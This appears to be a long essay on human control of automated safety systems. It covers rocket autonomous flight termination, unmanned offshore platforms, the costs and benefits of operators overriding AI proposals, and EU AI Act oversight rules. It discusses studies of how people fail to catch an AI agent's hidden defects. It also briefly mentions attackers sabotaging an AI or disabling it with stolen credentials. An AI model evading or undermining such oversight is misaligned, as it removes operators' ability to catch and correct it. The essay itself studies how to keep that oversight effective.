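Safety analysts draw destruct lines around the places they want to protect. If the rocket's predicted impact point crosses one, the AFSS ends the flight. The lines must be some distance from the nearest town because wreckage scatters and ending a flight takes time.

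As the rocket nears orbital speed, the predicted impact point moves rapidly ahead and finally disappears, since an object in orbit doesn't come down. The rules therefore also use gates, which are lines drawn across the planned path. At a perigee check gate, the AFSS compares the lowest point of the rocket's current orbit, its perigee, with a preset minimum. If the perigee is too low, the rocket could come down on land further along, so the system ends the flight while the debris would still fall in the sea. After a later gate, the AFSS switches off its own ability to fire, because the rocket no longer threatens anyone below and an explosion would only scatter debris in orbit.

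The AFSS also needs a rule for when it loses tracking data. Range planners set a "green number", which Space Systems Command's *Spaceport of The Future (SOTF) Strategic Guidance* (2023) explains as the duration of acceptable data loss. For example, if the predicted impact point was last seen 50 km from the nearest line and can move at no more than 5 km/s, it can't reach the line in under ten seconds. The system can wait that long for the data to return, minus the time it needs to end the flight.

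NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes software with three parts. A common core evaluates the rules, a "wrapper" fits the core to a particular rocket, and a file called the mission data load holds the rules and boundaries for one flight. For government and test launches, the range's safety office supplies the file. After the final prelaunch checks, nobody may change the system without that office's approval.

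The AFSS doesn't use machine learning or adjust its rules from one flight to the next, and engineers can test it on simulated flights to check that it fires when it should. Its good record is evidence for automating decisions that people can write down as rules and test in advance, but very little evidence that an AI could be trusted with decisions nobody has managed to specify.

Human judgment also remains, but people now exercise it weeks before the launch. An officer could recognise "obvious erratic flight" on a screen without defining it, whereas whoever writes the mission data load must define it in numbers, such as a maximum rate of turn. If the numbers are wrong, nobody on the ground can correct them after liftoff.

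### Three seconds and 15 kilometres

The predicted impact point moves much faster than the rocket. If the engines in the example add 23 m/s to the rocket's forward speed every second, each second of thrust moves the impact point about 5 km (23 × 220 metres) farther ahead, while the rocket itself moves forward only 1.2 km.

Brian Hall of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to end a flight, while an autonomous system takes milliseconds. At 5 km/s the difference looks like this:

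| Time to decide | Movement of the predicted impact point |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 25 km |
| 3 seconds | 15 km |
| 0.01 seconds | 50 m |

Analysts must allow for this distance when they draw the destruct lines. In this example, the line has to lie at least 15 km further from the town if a person makes the decision than if an AFSS does. A range that automates the decision can move the line those 15 km closer to the town, which gives the rocket more room before the system destroys it, or leave the line where it is and give the town a larger margin.

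The same calculation shows why shutting down the engines helps so much. The predicted impact point is calculated as if the engines were already off, so it barely moves once the thrust stops.

An AFSS also keeps working when the rocket is over the horizon, out of sight of the range's cameras and antennas. Wayne Monteith, who commanded the Cape's launch wing when a Falcon 9 first flew with an AFSS in 2017, told O'Callaghan that this opened up routes such as south from the Cape, where the layout of the ground stations had been an obstacle. He remembered that first launch as "very tense", although he had looked at all the data and was confident the system would work.

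### Fewer people, more launches

General Stephen Purdy, who commanded the Cape's launch range in 2022, estimated that a launch needs about 16 range systems with ground command and about five with an AFSS. Air Force Magazine also reports that the Space Force expected to free up 13 people once every launch company had switched. The bigger saving is probably in time. Burton Catledge, a retired Air Force colonel who now runs a company that serves spaceports, told O'Callaghan that the command equipment often took 72 hours to set up for a different rocket. The Space Force's goal for an AFSS launch is an hour or less, and each range has until October 2028 to reach it.

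*Enabling Massive Gains in U.S. Launch Frequency* (Schill, 2026) reports that launches from Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg, the two main American launch sites, rose from about 10 a year to more than 100 over about a decade. The AFSS seems to have played only a limited part in this increase, because the old system would have become a serious obstacle only at the higher launch rate. At 72 hours of setup per launch, 10 launches a year take up 30 days, while 100 take up 300. Even spread over two ranges, 300 days of setup leave little room for bad weather, repairs and postponed launches.

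Schill attributes most of the growth in launches to large groups of communications satellites in low orbit, above all SpaceX's Starlink, and also mentions falling launch costs. The rules changed too. From 2013, private companies could invest in infrastructure on government ranges. In 2021, the Space Force and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, agreed to accept each other's safety decisions. Part 450, the FAA's current launch regulation, lets one licence cover many launches. Schill is a Space Force officer writing about a Space Force success, but he credits most of it to factors other than the AFSS, which makes his account more believable.

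The switch has been slow. In November 2019 General John Raymond, who soon afterwards became the first head of the Space Force, told the industry to move to all-autonomous launches by the start of fiscal year 2026, which was 1 October 2025 (Defense Daily, 2020). SpaceX and Blue Origin had the equipment by 2022, but United Launch Alliance (ULA), an established supplier of government launches, did not, and the Space Force was waiting for ULA's new Vulcan rocket.

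Ground-based termination could continue after the deadline. Range commanders can waive individual safety requirements, and Space Systems Command planned to keep providing ground-based termination until the end of fiscal year 2030, five years after the deadline. Until then, the ranges have to maintain both systems. Youngson complained about maintaining the ground equipment on the Florida coast, where salt corrodes the radars and burrowing animals chew through the wires. The range also has to keep officers in practice for a decision that comes up on fewer and fewer launches. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants.

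After 2030 the ranges will have no human fallback for a rocket in flight. If the AFSS is faulty before liftoff, the rocket can stay on the pad. After liftoff, safety depends on the spare equipment on board.

### What people see without the key

People on the ground still watch the rocket, and Space Systems Command's rules of December 2022 require a "situational awareness" display for every AFSS launch. It shows the rocket's coordinates and a map of the predicted impact point, the planned path and the abort lines. It must also show whether the AFSS is in its destruct, safe or off state, and whether the display's data is still updating. Engine pressures and planned events, such as stage separation, are optional.

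The display has much looser requirements than the one the flight control officer used.

| | Officer with a destruct command | People watching an AFSS |
|---|---|---|
| New position | 10 times a second | every 2.5 seconds |
| Delay | generally under 0.25 seconds | under 5 seconds |
| Required reliability of the ground system | 99.9% | 97% |
| Use | deciding whether to destroy the rocket | locating debris, reporting, sending help |

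Space Systems Command considers these figures adequate for most launches, and the safety office can set others. At 5 km/s, a display that is five seconds late and 2.5 seconds from its next update shows a predicted impact point up to 37 km out of date. The people watching it could see that a flight had gone wrong, but they couldn't use it to time a destruct command, so giving them a key would be a bad idea.

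The rules also don't require the display to show how the AFSS is evaluating its own rules during the flight. Viewers must be told if it orders destruction, but not if it comes within a second of doing so. Analysts can study the recording afterwards. Leaving this information off the display is reasonable for a system nobody can override, but people on the ground may get no warning.

Space Launch Delta 30 is the unit that runs the Vandenberg range. Its web page *Flight Termination System* lists a separate document on what the range safety manager requires launch companies to show on the console on launch day.

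In the terms from the first section, people are out of the loop once the rocket leaves the pad, even if they are watching screens. Before liftoff they are still on the loop, because a government representative must be able to monitor the state of the AFSS until launch and call a hold over a voice line to the launch company.

### Starship's 40 seconds

SpaceX launched its Starship for the first time on 20 April 2023 from Boca Chica in Texas. The rocket left its expected path, and its autonomous flight safety system (AFSS) issued a destruct command. Starship broke up only "after an unexpected delay", according to the FAA (2023) letter that closed the investigation.

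O'Callaghan puts the delay at about 40 seconds, during which the largest rocket ever flown tumbled in one piece. SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it "took way too long to rupture the tanks" and that the rocket needed a much longer explosive cord. He also thought the thicker air lower down had helped break up the rocket. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt no one. Donald Edberg, who teaches rocket design at Cal Poly Pomona, said only the rocket's position over the sea had prevented something worse.

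The automated decision worked, but the explosives took 40 seconds to break up the rocket. A range officer would have sent the same command to the same charges, with the same delay. Even if automation had saved three seconds of human decision time, it would have cut the total only from 43 seconds to 40, or by 7%.

An officer might have acted before the AFSS did, since the mission rules allow for judgment about erratic flight and the rocket was visibly out of control. That would have fired the weak charges earlier, but nobody can work out from the public accounts what the result would have been. A separate command to shut down the engines might have done more. If any engines were still running, stopping them would have kept the predicted impact point over the sea during the delay before the rocket broke up. But the command would have needed its own route to the engines. As with the shared stop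 button in the previous section, a second decision-maker adds little if both rely on the same faulty device.

The investigation ended with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the AFSS. Before flying again, SpaceX had to show the FAA that it had completed the ones tied to public safety. The AFSS is harder to test than a plant's safety valve, which a technician can watch close. Engineers can run the decision software through as many simulated flights as they like, but no company destroys a complete rocket of a new design to measure how quickly it breaks up.

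Under Part 450, how reliable a flight safety system must be depends on how much harm a failed flight could do. For each way a flight could fail, the company calculates how many casualties to expect outside the areas it controls if that failure happened. If the figure is 0.01 or more, the rocket needs a flight safety system of the most reliable class. If it is between 0.001 and 0.01, a less demanding standard applies. An FAA advisory circular (2025) describes one accepted way to meet the lower standard with termination equipment that flies only once. Its first edition does not cover software, which leaves a gap for automated systems, where software decides whether to destroy the rocket.

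### When there are people on the rocket

On a crewed rocket, a mistaken destruct command kills the people aboard. Engineers who design destruct systems for satellite launches worry more that the charges will fail to fire when needed, so they accept some extra risk of destroying a rocket by mistake.

The usual way to make sure is to fit two independent units, either of which can fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to fire when needed (*p*) and a one in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake (*q*). For the pair,

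$$P(\text{fails to fire}) = p^2 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}, \qquad P(\text{fires by mistake}) \approx 2q = \frac{1}{500}$$

The second unit makes the rocket a thousand times less likely to survive when it should be destroyed, but twice as likely to be destroyed by mistake. A third unit would further increase the risk of a mistaken firing. NASA (2023), in a bulletin on reusing termination equipment from uncrewed rockets, therefore wants the protection inside each unit. A unit must not fire even after two separate faults, for instance because three switches in series must all close first. NASA also wants the system to arm itself only when firing is imminent. The Space Force's range rules require an arming switch too, but they allow it to be in the ground equipment, where it protects the launch crew and not the astronauts.

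The software has the same bias, according to NASA's 2024 bulletin. On an uncrewed rocket, a single error the software can't recover from may be enough to trigger destruction. On crewed flights, NASA generally requires the system to tolerate any single fault without destroying the vehicle. It may also have to delay the explosion so the crew can escape.

That delay protects the crew but increases the risk to the public. If an escape capsule pulls away from the rocket at 60 m/s², it is 270 metres clear after three seconds. In the same three seconds, at the speed used earlier, the predicted impact point moves 15 km closer to other people. The obvious solution is to stop the engines first, then release the capsule and fire the charges last, but this works only if the engines still respond to commands.

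NASA asks designers to assess what the crew and people on the ground should be able to see, command or override at each stage of the launch, rather than prescribing a fixed role for either. Letting the crew command an escape seems easy to justify, because escaping too early loses a rocket but saves the crew. Letting them cancel the rocket's destruction is much harder to defend. They would need three to five seconds, which may be too long to protect the people below, and they would be deciding how much danger to other people is acceptable to save their own lives.

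### On the pad

Before liftoff, a launch site is much more like a chemical plant. A team can't fill most large rockets days ahead, because liquid oxygen boils at −183 °C and liquid hydrogen at −253 °C. Loading starts with a small flow that chills the pipes and tanks. The flow increases until the tanks are nearly full, then a trickle replaces what boils away. Software runs the valves and pumps in sequence and stops if a pressure, temperature or level leaves its permitted range. The team has to work from a distance anyway, because it is dangerous to stand beside a rocket while it fills.

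SpaceX starts loading propellant into its Falcon 9 about 35 minutes before launch, and the rocket's own computers take over the countdown in the last minute. People approve the start and can still stop it, but they don't turn the valves themselves.

During NASA's Artemis I launch campaign in 2022, people made a mistake that software could have prevented, but also a repair that software could not have made. During a launch attempt in September, the team inadvertently sent a command that briefly raised the pressure in a hydrogen line. A large leak then ended the attempt, and NASA could not immediately say whether the pressure had caused it. In November, hydrogen leaked from a valve at the base of the launch tower. Three technicians walked out to the fuelled rocket and tightened the valve by hand, and the rocket launched that night.

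At the Space Force ranges, the flight control officer or another designated representative can call a hold in the countdown if the range's own equipment fails its launch criteria. The officer can also decide during the countdown that equipment listed as optional has become essential. On launches that the FAA licenses, the range reports its status to the company as "red" or "green". Space Systems Command requires a way to interrupt the firing sequence, which can be either a switch in the control centre or a voice call to someone else who stops the launch.

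The difference between pressing a switch and calling a hold by voice could matter in the last ten seconds before liftoff. Suppose a representative needs two seconds to notice that the AFSS has failed, then either one second to press a switch or two seconds to speak, with three more for the listener to understand and act. The switch takes three seconds in all and the call takes seven, so if a fault appears five seconds before liftoff, only the switch can stop the launch in time. These times are made up, but they are a good argument for letting the launch sequencer check the AFSS itself and stop the countdown automatically, with the representative there for faults that the sequencer can't recognise.

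A hold is safer than a reactor trip, but the propellants keep warming and boiling during it, and the rocket may miss the short period in which it can reach its orbit. The team may then have to drain the tanks and start again another day.

If the countdown stops after the command to ignite, the pad becomes more dangerous because the rocket might still lift off without warning. Range rules treat a failed ignition as a delayed one for 30 minutes unless somebody can show otherwise, and the destruct system stays ready throughout. Then the pad safety team checks that the ignition circuit is dead, has the explosives made safe and inspects the site before anyone else may return. Even on a launch with an autonomous flight safety system (AFSS), the range switches the system off only after people have confirmed that the rocket can no longer lift off.

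There is no good public evidence that an AI directs the countdown, the loading or the destruct decision at a working launch site. Space Systems Command's 2023 priorities for its ranges include cloud computing and data analytics but not AI. Launch companies publish little about their own software, so some may well use AI to advise the launch team by spotting a failing valve or sorting through sensor readings. The automation that has changed launch ranges so far uses fixed sequences, limits and map boundaries.

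## What does human control cost, and when is it worth having?

Launch ranges that stopped using the destruct key needed fewer people and less setup time. Removing a plant's operators would also save money, but human control has several costs, and an owner can often cut one without changing the others. Operators draw wages, and waiting for them to approve actions delays the plant's work. They sometimes intervene wrongly and spoil production. If they need to go inside to work on the plant, the owner also has to build stairs, shelters and exits.

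Wages are the easiest of these costs to estimate. Staffing one control-room post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about $700,000 at $80 an hour. The plant in the drill example earns $300,000 a day, so the post costs a little over two days' earnings. If an extra operator prevents one two-day stoppage a year, the plant saves $600,000, which covers most of the cost of the post.

The harm from wrong interventions is harder to estimate, because nobody sees what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. Rocket Lab's first Electron launch is an unusually clear case, because the company lost a rocket when the flight was ended needlessly.

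The cost of buildings and equipment is clearest offshore, where an owner has to transport operators, house them and be able to evacuate them.

### Offshore platforms without a crew

Norway's Oseberg H platform has produced oil and gas since October 2018 with nobody living on board. Operators run it from another platform 8 km away, and it has no toilet, according to Offshore Technology's *Inside the First Fully Automated Offshore Platform*. Maintenance crews are supposed to visit once or twice a year. Equinor's *Production start at Oseberg Vestflanken 2* puts the project's cost at 6.5 billion kroner, over 20% less than planned. That compares the project with its own estimate, so it doesn't show how much Equinor saved by leaving out the crew. A company spokesperson told Offshore Technology that unmanned production platforms could cost 30% less to build and 50% less to run than traditional ones.

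The engineering company Aker Solutions gave more detail, and smaller savings, for a floating vessel that would process and store oil. JPT's *Aker Solutions Shares New Details of Unmanned FPSO Concept* (2020) reports these estimates:

| | With a crew of 60 | Without a permanent crew |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours offshore, per year | 260,000 | 7,000 |
| Weight of the equipment above the hull | 20,000 tons | 10,000 tons |
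| Cost to build | about $2.0 billion | about $1.8 billion |
| Cost to run | – | 25–30% lower |

These are a designer's figures for a vessel that nobody had built.

Halving the weight of the equipment cuts the construction cost by only a tenth. Without a crew, the vessel needs no living quarters, lifeboats, cranes or fire-water pumps. But nobody is on board to make repairs, so the owner has to buy the most robust equipment available and replace whole modules when they fail. Aker Solutions expected to replace 35% of the systems above the hull over 20 to 25 years. The hull costs no less, because it has to resist fatigue better so that it needs fewer inspections. The vessel would also stop for 16 planned days a year, mostly so that people could inspect it. Visiting crews would depend on a service vessel for lifting, firefighting and escape.

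The 7,000 hours don't include the work of the people on shore who would monitor and operate the vessel. An owner can therefore get most of these savings by moving the operators ashore, where people still make every decision they made before. But the operators can no longer walk over to a valve the way technicians did at the Artemis launch tower.

Simpler platforms have a longer record. Ramboll's *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (2016), a study for the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, compares platforms that hold the tops of wells and send the oil elsewhere for most of its processing:

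| Platform | Usual visits | Maintenance hours on board, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Built much like a staffed one, with a fire-water system | weekly to almost daily | – |
| Simple, with a helicopter deck | every 2–4 weeks | 5,000–6,000 |
| Simple, reached by boat | every 3–5 weeks | 1,500–3,000 |
| Minimal, with no crane or shelter | every 6–24 months, in theory | under 500 |

The last two kinds are available 95% to 99.5% of the time, and the more complex ones less. Equipment meant to protect visitors causes some of the extra visits, because somebody has to come and check it. Ramboll recommends cutting fire and gas systems to the minimum because of the trips they require. The study had little published maintenance data, mostly from a few Danish platforms in the 1990s, and Ramboll supplemented it with its own experience and interviews.

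Ramboll also warns that design errors are extremely expensive to correct on an unmanned platform, and that visiting crews make many operational mistakes if they don't know the installation. Danny Brown of the engineering contractor KBR says that removing spare equipment can introduce new risks (Brown, in *Reducing offshore crews*).

Crews may visit a facility more often than planned. SPE's *How To Design an Unmanned Minimal Floating Platform* describes facilities that needed far more visits than their designers intended, partly because crews found it easier to go there than to solve a problem remotely. In Ramboll's data, for example, the smallest platforms, with one or two wells close to shore, get visits as often as twice a week because boats can reach them easily.

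The Norwegian company Aker BP is now building a larger test of the idea. Its Munin platform will have no living quarters, lifeboats or helicopter deck, and operators in Stavanger will be able to start, run and shut down the process plant from shore. Ulstein's *Yggdrasil defining the future of oil and gas* (2026) puts first production in 2027. Maintenance crews will sleep on a service vessel and cross to Munin by gangway. Aker BP avoids part of the cost of living quarters but has to pay for the vessel, which it has chartered for five years with options for five more.

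Even occasional visitors need a way out, and Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, found problems with Munin's. Havtil's June audit, *Aker BP* (2026), lists six breaches of the rules. Aker BP had set a wind limit for keeping the gangway connected but no limits for waves or currents, which could also cut off the crew's main escape route. The backup is a chute to life rafts, which small boats may have to tow clear of the platform, and nobody had yet tested that in realistic seas. Havtil also questioned the decision to keep all the breathing apparatus on the ship, where rescuers on Munin couldn't reach it if the gangway was lost. The audit took place during construction, so Aker BP had time to fix these problems.

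Onshore control rooms have had their own problems. Havtil (2026) found four breaches at the control room for Munin and its neighbours, including one in how Aker BP had qualified its automated sequences. At Equinor's control room for the Valemon field, the regulator found poor monitoring of the alarm system and a slow fire-water response, according to Offshore.

A platform can also have a crew for part of the time. The largest one in Munin's area was planned to alternate four weeks with a crew and two without, according to DNV's *Aker BP seeks operational success on Yggdrasil through an advanced digital twin*. It still needs beds and lifeboats, so the saving is mostly in staff and transport.

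### Forty proposals an hour

Moving operators to shore doesn't reduce the number of decisions they make. Suppose a supervisory AI makes 40 proposals an hour and an operator needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 120 minutes of work per hour, which would occupy two operators full-time without breaks. If the AI carries out most proposals itself and sends a tenth to an operator, the checking time falls to 12 minutes an hour.

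The delay grows faster than the load. If proposals arrive at random and each takes *t* minutes to check, the average wait before one operator gets to a proposal is

$$t_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\rho\,t}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that checking takes up.

| Proposals an hour | Minutes of checking an hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | under half a minute |
| 10 | 30 | 1.5 minutes |
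| 18 | 54 | 13.5 minutes |
| 40 | 120 | the queue never stops growing |

At 18 proposals an hour, the operator can just about keep up, but the average wait would take up more than half of the 25 minutes before the trip in the takeover example. Real waits would probably be longer, because an AI is likely to make most of its proposals when something is going wrong.

An operator who has to clear all 40 proposals an hour alone has 90 seconds for each. That is enough time to see whether a new setpoint looks reasonable, but probably not to find out whether the sensor behind it is faulty. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, an eight-hour shift will include about three errors among 320 proposals. An operator who approves everything unread will still make the correct decision about 317 times, so there will be little sign in how the plant runs that the operator has stopped checking.

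More time helps only if people use it to look for the right evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, or saw the evidence and misread it.

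A better display may not solve this either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that spelled out what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The speed is still useful to an operator with a queue.

If a person reviews only a tenth of the proposals, the AI can choose that tenth by sending the ones it is unsure about. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this method on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI alone got 68.9% right, and sending low-confidence questions to people raised that to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions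 it should send. The study used a small model, GPT-5-mini, and ordinary online participants, so a plant with a better-calibrated AI and trained operators might do better.

It is safer to have fixed rules that send a person every action that is costly or hard to reverse, plus a random sample of the rest. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates US food-assistance payments, supports the sampling. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their error target if reviewers looked only at flagged cases, and 25 did if reviewers also did ordinary checks on other cases. With perfect flagging, the figures were 21 and 27, so ordinary checks helped more when the AI missed more errors.

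### When an override helps

Even an operator with plenty of time can make things worse by overriding good actions. Suppose the AI's action is wrong with probability *p*, and each error causes a loss *L*. Operators correct a share *d* of the errors, but they also override a share *f* of the good actions, and each of those overrides causes a loss *M*.

Without an override, the average loss per action is *pL*. With one, the plant still suffers the errors that operators miss, and it also pays for their mistakes:

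$$p(1-d)L + (1-p)fM$$

The override helps if this is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

$$p\,d\,L > (1-p)\,f\,M$$

If operators catch 60% of the errors, the highest tolerable rate of wrong overrides is:

| The AI errs | Wrong override costs as much as an AI error | Wrong override costs a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.06% | 6% |

With the better AI, if a wrong override does as much harm as an AI error, operators can reject no more than six good actions in 10,000 before they do more harm than good. Few people could meet that standard. If a wrong override does only a hundredth as much harm as an error, they can reject up to six in 100.

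*EduPanel* (2026) measured *d* and *f* for a very different job, in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (*d*) and objected to 10% of the correct outputs (*f*). At those rates, if a false objection costs as much as an error, checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than about 18% of the time. If a false objection costs a hundredth as much as an error, that threshold falls to about 0.23%.

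The experts also often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong output and 17% after seeing a correct one, a small difference. An operator who doubts a setpoint but leaves it alone hasn't caught the error, so a plant that measures *d* on its simulator should count only corrections, not expressions of doubt.

Override is therefore worth most where stopping is cheap compared with the error it prevents. A two-day trip costs the example plant $600,000, which is cheap if it prevents a $100 million explosion but 120 times the cost of the error if it prevents $5,000 worth of spoiled product. In the second case, with an AI that errs 1% of the time, operators who catch 60% of its errors could afford only one needless trip per 20,000 good actions. They need a milder way to intervene, such as refusing the setpoint change. A plant that gives them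 one makes the same judgement more valuable, but a rocket in flight has no mild option.

The same calculation can include the cost of checking. Three minutes of an operator's time costs $4 at $80 an hour, so checking is worth the money when *pdL* is more than $4, ignoring wrong overrides. If an AI errs 1% of the time, an action is worth checking when its failure would cost more than about $670. If the AI errs 0.1% of the time, the threshold is about $6,700. An owner could use such a threshold to decide which proposals to send to a person.

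### What happens when people and AI decide together

Laboratory experiments usually count every mistake equally, which makes *M* equal to *L*. People should then tend to improve a weak AI's results and worsen a strong one's, and on average they do.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. It measured differences in *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of the scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54), but when the person was better alone, the combination did better than the person (*g* = 0.46). In over 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision, as an operator with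 an override does.

One of the experiments they describe used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Since the AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, the difference must come from how well people chose when to overrule it. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to gain 17 points. In the hotel review task, people and the AI together scored four points lower than the AI alone. If people corrected 30% of the AI's errors, they must also have changed about 17% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

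The average loss varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when looking only at studies from 2022–23. Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were also older than today's generative systems.

In the newest analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) drew 1,955 effect sizes for generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes included a test of the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the second result. AI agents also did the searching and extracted the numbers, and people checked only a small part of their work. The results varied so widely between experiments that the average can't be used to predict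 what will happen in any particular control room.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. It is plausible, though, because if the AI controls the setpoints and the operator plans repairs and restarts, neither is constantly second-guessing the other's decisions.

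X-ray experiments run by AI agents are closer to conditions in a working facility. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the person working with the agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors in three experiments. Although these rates are low, the person often found problems that needed scientific judgement. For example, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one material structure and away from another, which led the agents to find a bias in how they chose where to measure. The agents were better at tracing faults through code and logs. The person also made errors, mostly slips and misread statuses.

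### What the inequality leaves out

*d* is a fixed number in the inequality, but people may miss the same errors as the AI. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the AI was wrong on about 31% of the questions, and people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%. So people could have corrected less than a third of the AI's errors, even if every question they could correct had been sent to them. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But they improved mainly where the AI's suggestion was right, with no significant gain where it was wrong. In a plant, a false valve signal like the one at Milford Haven could mislead both the AI and the operator. *d* would fall further over the years as operators lost practice.

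Rare catastrophes are a problem because nobody knows *p* for them. If an AI handles *n* independent situations without an error, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 abnormal situations therefore takes about 3,000 in a row without an error, or 60 years at a plant that has 50 a year. Simulators can produce that many situations much faster, but only for known faults. The average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. A single loss of $100 million may bankrupt a company that could absorb 10,000 losses of $10,000 over many years.

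The AI's past error rate is no guide to the risk of sabotage, because an attacker can choose when the AI fails. If the AI is sabotaged, an operator who can lock it out may be the plant's main defence. But the override also gives attackers another target, since someone with a stolen operator password could switch off an AI that was working properly.

The inequality doesn't include accountability. Neighbours and insurers may want a named person who could have said no, even if that person doesn't improve the average decision. That is reasonable, but it is worth little if the person has 90 seconds per decision, because they would take the blame for choices they had no real chance to examine.

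### Removing people or keeping them

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes the case for removing people from decisions. Where the AI is already stronger, adding a person has repeatedly made the result worse unless someone designed the collaboration deliberately. The best reply is that an owner has to know the AI is stronger in the situation at hand. An owner can learn this from a few months of records for routine setpoints, but not for a fault nobody has seen before, when a mistake is likely to do the most damage.

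Offshore companies have a different reason for removing people, which is safety. JPT notes that helicopter crashes have killed dozens of oil and gas workers over the decades, and Ramboll found no reported lost-time injuries on unmanned platforms in Danish waters. This is a strong argument for getting people off the platform, but it has little bearing on whether people or AI should make the decisions, since human operators can make them from shore.

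In Smart Industry's *Autonomy is a journey, not a switch*, Pier Vittorio Rebba of the automation company ABB argues that human caution reduces output, because operators always leave a safety margin and the plant never runs at its true limit. He calls the lost output substantial but doesn't give a figure, and ABB sells the software that would recover it. AI can also run a plant cautiously. In the dangerous scenarios of Alhazmi's simulation, the AI kept the reactant feed about 19% below the conventional controller's rate. Rebba doesn't expect plants to be unmanned in the near or medium term. He says conventional optimisation software often pays for itself in about six months, and owners can install it without removing anyone from the control room.

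Lantu, Lestari and Putri (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop*, reviewed 134 papers and argued for keeping people because fully automated factories are prone to fail in rare events. They may well be right, but their review is weak evidence because it excluded studies that dealt only with pure automation, which made it very unlikely to show such factories coping well. They also cite a Fanuc plant in Japan where robots have built robots in the dark since 2001, though the work there is narrow and well defined. The best objection to their argument is that people are also unreliable in rare events, especially after years of watching a screen.

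Tesla is a well-known example of removing people too early. In 2017 its chief executive, Elon Musk, boasted that programming robots to build cars quickly would give the company an advantage over established carmakers. By April 2018 he was saying that excessive automation had been his mistake (Business Standard). Tesla had missed its first-quarter target of 2,500 Model 3 cars a week. Musk said the robots had slowed production and that the company had scrapped a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" because it didn't work (SupplyChainBrain). He turned back to human workers (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*).

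Excessive automation was only one of the causes of the delay, and the account is Musk's own. The robots were doing physical assembly, so the case is weak evidence about whether an AI should choose setpoints. It is more useful for showing what it takes to reverse a decision to automate. Tesla could bring people back because its car factory had room for them to work. The owner of a vessel with no beds, lifeboats or control room would have to rebuild it first.

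## What do laws and standards require?

Owners can decide how much human control to pay for, as long as they meet any legal minimum. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the EU's AI Act allows fully automated operation, provided that people can oversee the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Much of the AI in factories and chemical plants will probably fall outside that class.

### What Article 14 asks for

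The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the oversight rule as it has stood since July 2026. The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that sells it, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the company that uses the system, to carry out.

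The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong and interpret its output correctly. They must also keep in mind that people tend to rely on such systems too much. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all. They also need a stop button "or a similar procedure" that stops the system in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a riskier or more autonomous system needs stronger oversight.

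An introductory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits it can't override, and that its overseers need competence, training and authority. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. Only remote biometric identification needs two people to confirm a result, with exceptions for police and border control. In a plant, it can be enough for an operator to monitor the system and intervene when necessary.

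The stop requirement is less clear for a plant than for a single machine, because the "system" that must halt is the AI, and halting it halfway through a manoeuvre may leave the reactor unsafe. The article is best read as requiring the provider to plan for the reactor's safety too, since its purpose is to reduce risks to health and safety. It also sets no minimum time that people must be able to run the plant without the AI. A plant might comply with a button that shuts everything down, even if its crew would struggle to restart it.

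### Which plants the AI Act covers

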